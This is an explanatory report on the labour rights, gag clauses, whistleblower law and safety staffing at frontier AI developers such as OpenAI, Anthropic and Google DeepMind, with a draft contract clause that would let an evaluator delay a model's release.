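# Labour and safety conditions for staff at frontier AI developers, and how they can be enforced

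## Who the workers are, which conditions are in dispute, and what makes a condition enforceable

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their labour and safety conditions are the terms on which people build and test these models: how long they work, how many of them look for dangers in a model and with how much computing power, what they may say about their findings, whether they may decline a task, and on what grounds the company may dismiss them.

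In most industries, terms like these matter mainly to the employer and the employee, but at frontier AI developers they also matter to people outside the company. Kate Andrias, a professor at Columbia Law School, gives the usual reason in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*: the people who write the code and train the models can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. Andrias concludes that these workers should have a say in what they build. But a say is only useful if the company can be made to act on it, and many of these companies' safety commitments are voluntary. So it matters who could make the company keep each condition, and how quickly.

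### The workforce

Frontier AI developers rely on four groups of workers. Capability researchers design and train more capable models. Safety staff find, measure, reduce or monitor the models' risks. They include alignment researchers (who study how to make a model do what its developers intend), evaluators, security staff and the people who respond to incidents. Engineers build and run the software and computing clusters that both kinds of research depend on. Contractors test models, for instance by trying to provoke harmful answers or by grading outputs. Andrias describes a longer labour chain that includes cloud workers, data annotators, content moderators and vendors spread across many firms. Many employment rights belong only to employees, not to contractors.

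Nobody seems to have a proper count of frontier-lab employees. The figure in circulation comes from Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. The company says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, while the three believe it was for safety advocacy. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in his newsletter, thezvi, Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", herself included, made up about 8 to 10% of all frontier-lab employees. The letter, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Wang's percentages imply a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, but she called her figure a guesstimate, so this total is also rough.

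Company headcounts allow a rough check of Wang's total. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to the stock-market filing summarised in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Mint's *AI boom?*, which relays a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people. Together the two companies employ between 9,800 and 13,300 people, depending on how much of its planned hiring OpenAI has done. Under Wang's total, that leaves about 700 to 7,000 for Google DeepMind, Meta's AI staff and xAI combined. The bottom of that range looks too small, but the headcounts include sales and other business staff, whom Wang may not have meant to count. Her guess is probably of the right order of magnitude,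 but it doesn't show how many of these people do safety work.

Headcount is also a weaker measure of how much work gets done than it used to be. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, by Apexa Rai, reports that Anthropic's filing put the share of code contributions written by its own model, Claude, at more than 90% in September 2026. The daily volume of code per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing the model's work, and Anthropic also uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits. A dispute about workload at such a company is therefore partly about how much of this output a human checks.

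### Five kinds of condition

An ordinary labour term protects the worker's own interests, such as pay, rest and security, while a public-safety term protects people outside the company. A quick test is who is worse off when the company breaks the term. The examples below are illustrations unless a source is named.

- Hours and workload are ordinary labour terms. An example is a limit on overnight on-call shifts, with paid rest afterwards. Such a limit has some safety value too, since a tired evaluator misses things, but the person who loses sleep is the one with the complaint.
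- Numbers and resources for safety work are mainly public-safety terms. A company might agree that no test for dangerous capabilities starts with fewer than four qualified evaluators, or that safety research gets a fixed share of the computing power. If it breaks the rule, the evaluators may not suffer at all.
- Freedom to speak, inside the company and outside it, is both. An evaluator who may send a worrying result to the board without a manager's permission is protecting the public. The same freedom lets her compare salaries with a colleague.
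- The right to refuse work is also both. An engineer might hold a right to decline to switch off a monitoring system until someone has reviewed the decision, with other duties in the meantime. This differs from asking the company to refuse something. In April 2026, Andrias writes, more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down classified military work; that was a demand about Google's customers, and it would not have let any one of the signatories step aside.
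- Protection from dismissal is an ordinary labour term, for example a right to written reasons and a hearing before the job ends. The other four depend on it. Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, recalls that Google fired 50 employees in 2024 who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

Whether a term is a safety rule or a working condition can depend on its wording. "At least eight evaluators on every release" reads as a safety rule, while "no evaluator covers more than one release at a time" reads as a limit on workload, though the two might produce the same number of evaluators. Most labour law exists to protect workers' interests as workers, so it will often be more likely to cover a term written as a workload limit.

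### A test for enforceability

A condition counts as enforceable here if it has five things:

- a definite duty, so that an outsider could tell whether the company had performed it;
- a person with the right to claim it;
- a body that can decide the claim, such as a court, a tribunal, an arbitrator or a regulator;
- a remedy that body can impose;
- arrival in time, meaning that the remedy comes while it can still change the outcome.

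Suppose a company publicly pledges to "prioritise safety" in everything it releases. The pledge is too vague to enforce, because almost any conduct is compatible with it. A company that tests a model for only two days could still claim to have prioritised safety. The pledge also gives no particular person a right to enforce it, so no one can ask a court to rule on a breach or grant a remedy. A public authority might still pursue the company if the statement misled customers or investors, but it would be enforcing the law on deception. The likely result would be a penalty or a correction after the model was already on sale.

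Suppose the same company's employment contract with its head of evaluation gives her ten working days with the final version of each model before anyone outside the company can use it. This condition is much easier to enforce because the duty is definite, although the parties could disagree about which version is "final" if the company retrains the model on day eight. She can bring a claim in court, or before an arbitrator if the contract sends disputes to one.

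Getting a useful remedy is harder, because courts normally compensate a breach of contract with money, based on the claimant's loss, and she loses no money when a test is cut short by a week. She needs an order that delays the release, and she needs it within days, but an ordinary lawsuit takes months or years. The contract could have dealt with this in advance, perhaps by making her signature a condition of release or by naming an arbitrator who must rule within 48 hours. Without such a provision, the clause has the first three elements but may not have the last two.

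Google's promises to DeepMind failed in a similar way. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, Lovely writes, it agreed to clauses that barred any military use of DeepMind's technology and gave an independent ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence the laboratory built. The board met once, in 2015. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, but stayed after Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff. In 2025 Google dropped the part of its AI policy that had excluded applications likely to cause harm. The 2014 clauses were part of a contract, which initially made them stronger than any published pledge. But the founders who had negotiated the sale were presumably best placed to insist on them, and researchers who joined later had no obvious claim under someone else's contract. Lovely mentions no court or arbitration ruling on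 the clauses.

### At-will employment and unfair dismissal

Most employees of the American developers work at will, as is usual in the United States. Their employer may dismiss them without notice, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no stated reason. In a post that thezvi reprinted, Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, told staff at every laboratory, "You can be fired any moment". Forbidden reasons include discrimination and retaliation for organising with colleagues or for certain reports of wrongdoing. A contract can also promise more security. A dismissed employee who suspects a forbidden reason has to bring a claim and support it with evidence.

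In Britain, by contrast, an employer must have a fair reason for dismissal, such as redundancy, conduct or capability, and must follow a fair process (Virginia Allen, *UK Government Reforms Unfair Dismissal Regime*, 2026). The process can be short for gross misconduct, though some formalities still apply. In other cases it can take several months, so employers sometimes offer an agreed exit instead. An employee who thinks the dismissal was unfair can bring a claim to an employment tribunal.

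Until the end of 2026, an employee needs two years' service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, and the tribunal can award no more than 52 weeks' gross pay or £123,543, whichever is lower, for the employee's loss. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts the qualifying period to six months and abolishes the cap, according to the UK government's *Factsheet* on unfair dismissal. Regulations set 1 January 2027 as the date for both changes, as Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains. The time limit for bringing most tribunal claims has already risen from three months to six, for events on or after 1 October 2026. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026) advises members of the postal and telecoms union of this change.

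A researcher who joined a London laboratory in March 2026 can bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim if she is dismissed on 15 January 2027, but not if she is dismissed on 15 December 2026. The law can add a week's statutory notice to the employment, so an instant dismissal on 28 December is treated as taking effect on 4 January, and the six-month rule applies. However, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) warns that a quirk in the regulations may leave the old cap on compensation in place for such a dismissal.

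The cap on unfair-dismissal compensation hardly mattered for most British workers. The *Factsheet* counts 646 reported awards in 2023/24, with a median of £6,746. It mattered more for highly paid staff. Mondaq's *The Cap On Unfair Dismissal Compensation Will Be Completely Removed* notes that high earners often alleged discrimination or whistleblowing because those claims are uncapped, and suggests that lost share awards may now feature in ordinary unfair-dismissal claims. At AI developers, shares can be worth far more than salary. However, Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Unfair Dismissal Reform* (2026) stresses that tribunals will still compensate only actual and projected loss, and that the dismissed employee must try to reduce it. A researcher whom a rival hires within a month may therefore have little lost salary to claim, though she may also have lost shares.

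Under the five-part test, unfair-dismissal law has a definite duty, a claimant, a tribunal and a remedy. It is weakest on time, where the law firm Faegre Drinker points to a significant backlog of tribunal cases. It also protects an employee's job but does not block a model's release, so a safety researcher can win her case a year after the release she objected to. Only employees have this right, so contractors are not covered. The Act does not change protections that never required a period of service, such as those against discrimination and dismissal for whistleblowing.

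### The means of enforcement

Six mechanisms could give force to the five kinds of condition.

- Employment contracts and company policies set out what the employer and the employee owe each other, including confidentiality, severance and shares.
- Staffing rules make an activity, such as training or releasing a model, depend on a minimum number of qualified people or a minimum share of resources.
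- Whistleblower statutes forbid retaliation against people who report specified kinds of wrongdoing or danger through specified channels.
- Collective action is pressure by employees acting together, through letters, refusals, strikes or bargaining, which US labour law protects when it concerns their interests as employees.
- Union recognition obliges an employer to negotiate with a union on behalf of a defined group of workers, and in Britain a public body can impose it.
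- Public orders are binding directions or conditions that a court, regulator, attorney general or public purchaser places on a particular company.

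## What employment contracts and company policies bind

The employment contract is the most widely available of these mechanisms, because every employee of a frontier developer has one. But the company's lawyers drafted it, and most of its promises are made by the employee to the company. A researcher who joins typically signs an offer letter, an agreement on confidentiality and inventions, the rules of a share plan, and a statement that she will follow company policies. In the United States, she often signs an arbitration agreement too. When she leaves, the company may ask her to sign an exit agreement. Some contracts also restrict where she can work next. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes waits of up to a year for some senior staff at Google DeepMind.

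As a rule, only the parties to a contract can sue under it. A company can therefore sue a researcher who breaks a promise to keep quiet, but if she keeps the promise and people outside the company come to harm, the contract gives them no claim against anyone.

### Confidentiality

A confidentiality term binds a researcher while she works for the company and usually for as long afterwards as the information stays secret. If she breaks it, the company can dismiss her, sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop disclosing the information. Courts can grant a temporary injunction within days, and employees rarely have a remedy that fast against the company.

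Confidentiality terms can reach well beyond trade secrets. In 2016 a Google employee sued over the company's confidentiality rules. He alleged that Google made staff spy on one another through a programme called "Stopleaks", which required them to report disclosures of confidential information, and that it could dismiss or sue anyone who broke the rules (Fortune, 2016). Google replied that it often shares product plans and confidential business information with its staff. Staff get this access in exchange for confidentiality, and evaluators need access to an unreleased model to find its dangers.

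In California, an employer may not require staff to keep their wages or working conditions secret as a condition of employment. In *Doe v. Google*, a California court had to compare Google's terms with that rule. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for labour disputes, has also struck down agreements at T-Mobile USA and other companies that could discourage workers from discussing their concerns.

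An evaluator in San Francisco is probably freer to disclose that three people cover every release and work until midnight than how the model scored on a test about pathogens. The score may matter far more to the public, but it looks like business information, so she would need a whistleblower statute to protect her if she reported it.

### Vested equity and the OpenAI exit agreements

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when the critic reveals no secret, so it covers statements that a confidentiality term does not. A former researcher who reads a newspaper report about her old employer and calls the company reckless has disclosed nothing, yet she may have broken the clause. The company can sue her for damages or an injunction, but damages are hard to prove because it would have to show what one person's opinion cost it.

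OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' shares at risk. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, wrote in May 2024, in a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, that it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the share awards they had already earned by working there.

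Under an ordinary non-disparagement clause, the company must sue and prove both a breach and a loss. Under OpenAI's terms, the company could cancel a former employee's shares, and she would then have to sue to recover them, against a far richer opponent and without her largest asset. The secrecy term made this worse, because former employees could not easily compare documents or share the cost of a lawyer.

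Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk by refusing to sign exit papers with a non-disparagement term. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. In late May 2024 the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, released them from their non-disparagement terms except where the obligation was mutual, and said it was removing such terms from its standard exit papers. No court had ruled on the agreements, so it remained unclear whether OpenAI could lawfully have cancelled the equity.

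In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI, according to a Guardian report that Kip Currier reposted. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the companies for four things:

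- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity;
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture in which staff can criticise openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter was not binding. By then, OpenAI had largely conceded the part of the first request about criticism and equity. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would have to give up its claim for breach of confidentiality.

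OpenAI's publicly known position is still the one it took in May 2024, that its ordinary exit papers contain no non-disparagement clause and that former employees who criticise the company keep their vested shares. Ordinary confidentiality duties remain, and a negotiated settlement can still include a promise of silence. The contract OpenAI offers in December 2026 does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check its wording. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind engineer, looked into other laboratories' terms and found no clause as restrictive as DeepMind's. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI has kept its word, because the 2024 agreements were secret too.

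Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Sam McCandlish, one of its cofounders, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, and that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was now free to say so. He added that Anthropic would still honour existing agreements, such as mutual ones. One signatory replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms, and he disputed any suggestion that the earlier agreements had merely been ambiguous. Anthropic had since released him from the agreement, and he acknowledged that McCandlish might not have known about it.

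### The lifetime ban at Google DeepMind

The DeepMind clause came to light on 21 October 2026, through two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work.

Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She learned of Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government, when Google dismissed American staff for protesting against it in 2024. In April 2026 Google announced a contract for classified work with the Pentagon. The next day she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Her resignation letter to colleagues was titled "Stay Human". In Democracy Now!'s *Meet AI Engineer Who Resigned from DeepMind* (2026), she said that talk of AI agents "going rogue" distracts from the human choice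 to deploy these systems without red lines.

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier in October, objected to the lack of oversight. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, he told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its models and could see little of what it did with them. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Google responded that it reviews such contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles.

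On 21 October the BBC published an interview in which Liguori said that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Kirsch posted the clause on X, from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures, the reports of wrongdoing or danger that British law protects from retaliation. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which draws on Washington Post reporting, reports that current staff in Britain then checked their own contracts and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

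On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson announced that Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires and removed the part of the clause that applied after employment. New hires still may not disparage Google while they work there. Existing staff keep their contracts, which include the lifetime ban, and people who have already left can rely only on the executive's statement. NDTV reports that employees told the Post they wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts too. By 1 December, according to Steinhorn, Google was looking to amend those contracts retroactively.

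Kirsch has said that he had already raised the clause internally, in a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing changed. The executive's statement came nine days after Kirsch and Liguori went public. It is unclear whether the publicity prompted the concession, since the spokesperson's "recently" could mean that Google had rewritten the new-hire terms beforehand. Still, staff could see that an internal complaint had brought no visible result, while a concession followed soon after public criticism. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) credits Liguori with inspiring other employees to fight the clause.

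### Section 43J and the effect of a void clause

British law already overrides part of the DeepMind clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and their employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. This applies even if the contract doesn't mention an exemption, so workers keep the right to make these disclosures despite the omission Kirsch complained of.

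A clause that would prevent a protected disclosure is void only to that extent, and the rest of it survives. A protected disclosure has to contain information, and the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of the failures listed in the statute, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. The conditions also depend on the recipient, and are stricter for a worker who goes to a newspaper than for one who goes to her employer.

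Suppose a former evaluator reports, through a channel the statute covers, that a released model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent and that managers knew. Because this is information about a danger to health, section 43J would very probably override the clause. If she instead tells a podcast that the company's leaders have lost their moral bearings, she is giving an opinion, and section 43J does not protect her. Much of what Liguori told the BBC, for example that Google's military work made her ashamed to work there, is closer to the podcast remark.

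If Google sued over a remark like that, it would also struggle to prove a financial loss. Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a court should not normally restrain publication before trial unless the company is likely to win. A judge might also be reluctant to enforce a lifetime ban. One DeepMind employee doubted that the clause was enforceable, but thought that if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

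Intimidation works because the employee has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled. The clause she signed does not mention section 43J. Say she guesses that speaking carries a 2% chance of losing £500,000 in damages and lawyers' fees. That is an expected loss of £10,000 for a statement that benefits the public but not her, and she can avoid the loss by staying silent. She may also worry about her next job, which section 43J does not protect. Good legal advice would lower her estimate of the risk, but she has to pay for it, and a careful lawyer will not tell her that the risk is zero.

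It is harder to say how much the DeepMind clause deterred staff from speaking, since nobody can count those who kept quiet because of it. Liguori and Kirsch both ignored it, and IBTimes UK mentions no legal action against either. Some of their colleagues learned of the clause only after the BBC interview, so it could not have deterred them before then. It probably had the most effect on staff who had read their contracts closely and were already thinking of speaking.

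### Arbitration

An arbitration clause requires the employer and the employee to take their disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The arbitrator can usually grant the same remedies as a court. However, hearings are private and decisions are seldom published, so a researcher may never learn that another researcher won with the same complaint. American employers can also require staff to bring their cases individually, which stops colleagues from sharing the legal costs.

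The main proposals in Congress to protect AI whistleblowers would bar arbitration agreements signed before a dispute begins. Sayidali and colleagues support this because, they argue, companies use such agreements to keep disputes out of view. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act voids ordinary arbitration clauses that would keep a worker out of an employment tribunal, except in a few regulated kinds of settlement.

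Arbitration is private, which is a disadvantage for the public, but it can be quick. Some arbitration rules provide an emergency arbitrator within about a day of a request, faster than most courts can act. An employee whose complaint concerns next week's release might prefer arbitration to an open hearing next year, if the contract lets the arbitrator order a delay.

### Company policies and public pledges

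Most contracts require employees to follow the current version of company policies. The same documents often state that the policies are not part of the contract and that the company may change them at any time. The company can therefore fire an employee for breaching its confidentiality policy, but she cannot sue for breach of contract if the company ignores its own safety policy.

Google's weapons pledge was weaker still. The AI principles it published in 2018 ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new principles without those prohibitions. According to a former employee's account in Transformer, Hassabis then told an interviewer that nothing about the principles had changed. The employee pointed out the contradiction on an internal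 channel, and many colleagues expressed disappointment, but the employee could do little more.

Google had made the promise to the world at large, so no particular person could claim it, as with a pledge to "prioritise safety". A judge would also have had to decide what counts as a weapon's main purpose, or which international norms apply. Google had also kept the power to rewrite its own principles. Employers can have a similar power even over promises to staff about their own jobs, as the California Supreme Court's 2000 decision in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* shows. Pacific Bell had told its managers that it would keep them employed as long as business conditions allowed, and later withdrew the policy. The court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, if it does not interfere with benefits staff have already earned.

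A pledge or policy can give someone a claim in three situations.

A company policy can become binding if the employment contract incorporates it as a term, but the wording has to be precise enough. In *Kaur v MG Rover* (2004), the English Court of Appeal held that a collective agreement's promise of "no compulsory redundancy" was an aspiration and did not enter the individual contracts. In 2024, the UK Supreme Court upheld an injunction that stopped Tesco from dismissing warehouse staff and rehiring them without a pay supplement. Their contracts included the supplement, which Tesco had negotiated with their union and described as permanent. A safety term needs the same kind of remedy, but a safe release is much harder to define than a permanent pay supplement. Fortune (2026) reported in May that DeepMind staff who want a union have asked for the 2018 weapons pledge to be restored. A collective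 agreement could in principle make that pledge a term of their contracts.

In the United States, an employee can base a claim on promissory estoppel, a rule that can hold someone to a promise without a contract if another person reasonably relied on it. A researcher who turned down a job elsewhere because OpenAI had promised her 20% of its computing power for safety research might bring such a claim, if the promise to her was clear enough. If she won, she would probably get money for what she gave up rather than the computing power.

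In England the same rule works mainly as a defence, which gives Google's statement of 30 October more weight than an ordinary policy announcement. Suppose a DeepMind researcher leaves in January and criticises Google, relying on an executive's assurance to staff that the clause would not apply to leavers. If Google sued, she would have a good argument that it must stand by that assurance. But she would still have to make that argument in litigation, and Google could probably withdraw the assurance for the future by giving reasonable notice. A signed amendment to her contract would remove both risks.

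The third is a misleading statement to investors. If a company raises money by claiming that outsiders test every model before release, and its executives know this is false, investors may sue and a securities regulator may act. An employee who holds shares could sue as an investor, but her claim would be for the money she lost on the shares. Courts tend to treat general statements about caring for safety as too vague to mislead anyone.

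### What the five developers publish on raising concerns

Speak-up policies explain how staff can report a problem and usually promise that nobody will retaliate. For most staff, these policies are the closest thing to a written right to object on safety grounds. The five developers publish quite different amounts of their policies.

- OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. It provides internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, confirms that staff may report to government agencies and forbids retaliation.
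- Anthropic has an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules that tie safeguards to what its models can do. McCandlish described the line as open to any employee, without fear of retaliation. The October 2024 version of that policy also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists.
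- Google DeepMind relies on Google's company-wide arrangements. A spokesperson cited dedicated channels for concerns "ranging from business ethics to misconduct" and strict policies against retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.
- Meta, too, has a general code of conduct with a ban on retaliation. As listed companies, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet must also let staff complain anonymously about accounting and auditing, a rule that has nothing to do with model safety.
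- xAI has published the least. Its risk management framework of August 2025 refers briefly to whistleblower protection for staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety.

OpenAI's policy is the fullest of these documents, and Anthropic's is the most specific about AI, because a breach of a published safety rule is clearer to report than a general worry. None of the five helps much when an employee's report gets no answer. In most of them, the company promises a reporting channel and no retaliation, but it can keep both promises without changing what it does, as seems to have happened after Kirsch's September disclosure.

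It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a company keeps its promise not to retaliate. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She flatly denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff draw their own conclusions from it. Liguori said she felt that people at DeepMind were being watched and feared for their careers. Google denies that its staff lack safe ways to speak up.

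### Drafting a safety term that a researcher could enforce

A speak-up promise becomes much stronger when it moves into an individual contract with a deadline and a decision-maker. A clause for an evaluator might read like this:

> If the Employee reasonably believes that a model has failed a test listed in Schedule 1, she may report this in writing to the board's safety committee. The Company will not release that model to anyone outside the Company until the committee has answered her in writing, with reasons, or until ten working days after her report, whichever comes first. No confidentiality or non-disparagement term applies to the report. The Company will not dismiss or demote the Employee, or reduce her shares, because of the report. If it does any of these things within twelve months of the report, it must prove that it had another reason. Either party may refer a dispute to the arbitrator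 named in Schedule 2, who will decide within 72 hours and may order the Company to delay the release or to keep the Employee in her post. The Company may change this clause only with the Employee's signed consent.

The schedule of tests makes the duty definite, because an outsider can read the list of tests and pass marks and see whether a model failed one. If the duty depended on "a serious safety concern" instead, people would argue about what is serious. The release date and the committee's answer are also easy to verify.

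The evaluator brings the claim herself, because the promise is to her. She does not have to show a financial loss, because the arbitrator can order a delay. The 72-hour limit falls within the ten working days. If the company ignored the order, she would need a court to enforce it, but she could take the arbitrator's decision to that court.

The sentence about proof addresses the problem in the OpenAI executive's case. An employee can seldom show what her managers were thinking, whereas the company has the emails and performance reviews. Twelve months is arbitrary, but a shorter period would tempt the company to wait it out, and a longer one would make it nervous about hiring anyone on these terms. The express mention of shares prevents the company from doing what OpenAI could do before May 2024, and the last sentence removes the company's power to amend.

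The clause lets the evaluator delay the release and get a written answer, but not veto it. A committee that wanted to release the model could reply the same afternoon with two paragraphs of reasons. But its members would be on record as having known about the failed test when they decided, which could later matter to a regulator or a court. The company would probably want a limit in return, such as one report per version of the model, so that a single employee could not hold up a product indefinitely.

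The company could also pay an evaluator to give up the clause. Because the contractual right belongs to her, she can sign it away in a settlement without the consent of the people it was meant to protect.

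## Staffing, hours and resources for safety work

An evaluator can report a failed test only if the company had enough people, computing power and time to run it. Executives at the frontier developers decide how much of each to provide. No American or British statute seems to set a minimum for any of them at an AI company, so a chief executive who expands a safety team can reverse the increase within months.

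### How the companies divide people and computing power

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) explains that OpenAI's leaders set computing budgets every quarter and that researchers can request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites several people close to the company who said that executives often refused requests for computing power from researchers who did not work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still takes up most of the company's computing power and investment. Both accounts may be accurate, since work on the next language model could also count as foundational research, but neither includes a figure for safety.

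OpenAI has also opened and closed several safety teams. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. Fortune reported that at least eight more safety researchers had left by August, including cofounder John Schulman. OpenAI set up a smaller Mission Alignment group that September, then closed it in February 2026 and moved its six members into research and product teams. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems, left in July 2026. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, counts him as the sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years.

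Chen then put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president for research and safety, to give them earlier influence over decisions about models and releases. He also wrote that safety work was harder than ever to coordinate because OpenAI now trained models much faster and released them more often. OpenAI reassigned the members of both groups, so closing them did not necessarily reduce the number of people working on safety, but it made that number harder to track from outside.

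Anthropic has published more about its staffing. In April 2026 its security team began a company-wide push to strengthen defences. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet exit criteria before it returned to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The 150 engineers equal just under 3% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September. Paying customers would demand some of the engineers' work anyway, such as keeping the service reliable.

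A second move followed on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called such steps voluntary and unilateral and hoped to formalise them over time. Until they are formalised, the company can move the staff back at any time.

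Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety here includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

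News outlets disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Infobae and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* report it as safety's share of the computing power used for research led by AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as agent-led research's share of all research computing power. If Infobae and Globes are right, safety's share of computing power was about twice as large in agent-led research as in Anthropic's research as a whole.

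The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week. The company adds that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model, so the share of researchers' time may be higher. OpenAI's nearest figure covers monitoring models at work, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6% for research. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring required about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

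None of the five developers seems to publish a regular count of its safety staff that defines who is included. Outsiders have tried to use published research as a substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that safety's share of Anthropic's published research fell steadily, but acknowledged that the rest of the company may simply have started to publish more. Counting publications also misses security and incident-response staff, who publish little.

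### OpenAI's 20% pledge

When OpenAI launched the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to that amount, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for flex capacity. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Tech Brew, citing an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, put the team's actual share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

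The team could not easily have proved a breach, because OpenAI never told it how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed three possible readings. If the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 equals 100 units, they come out like this:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
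| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

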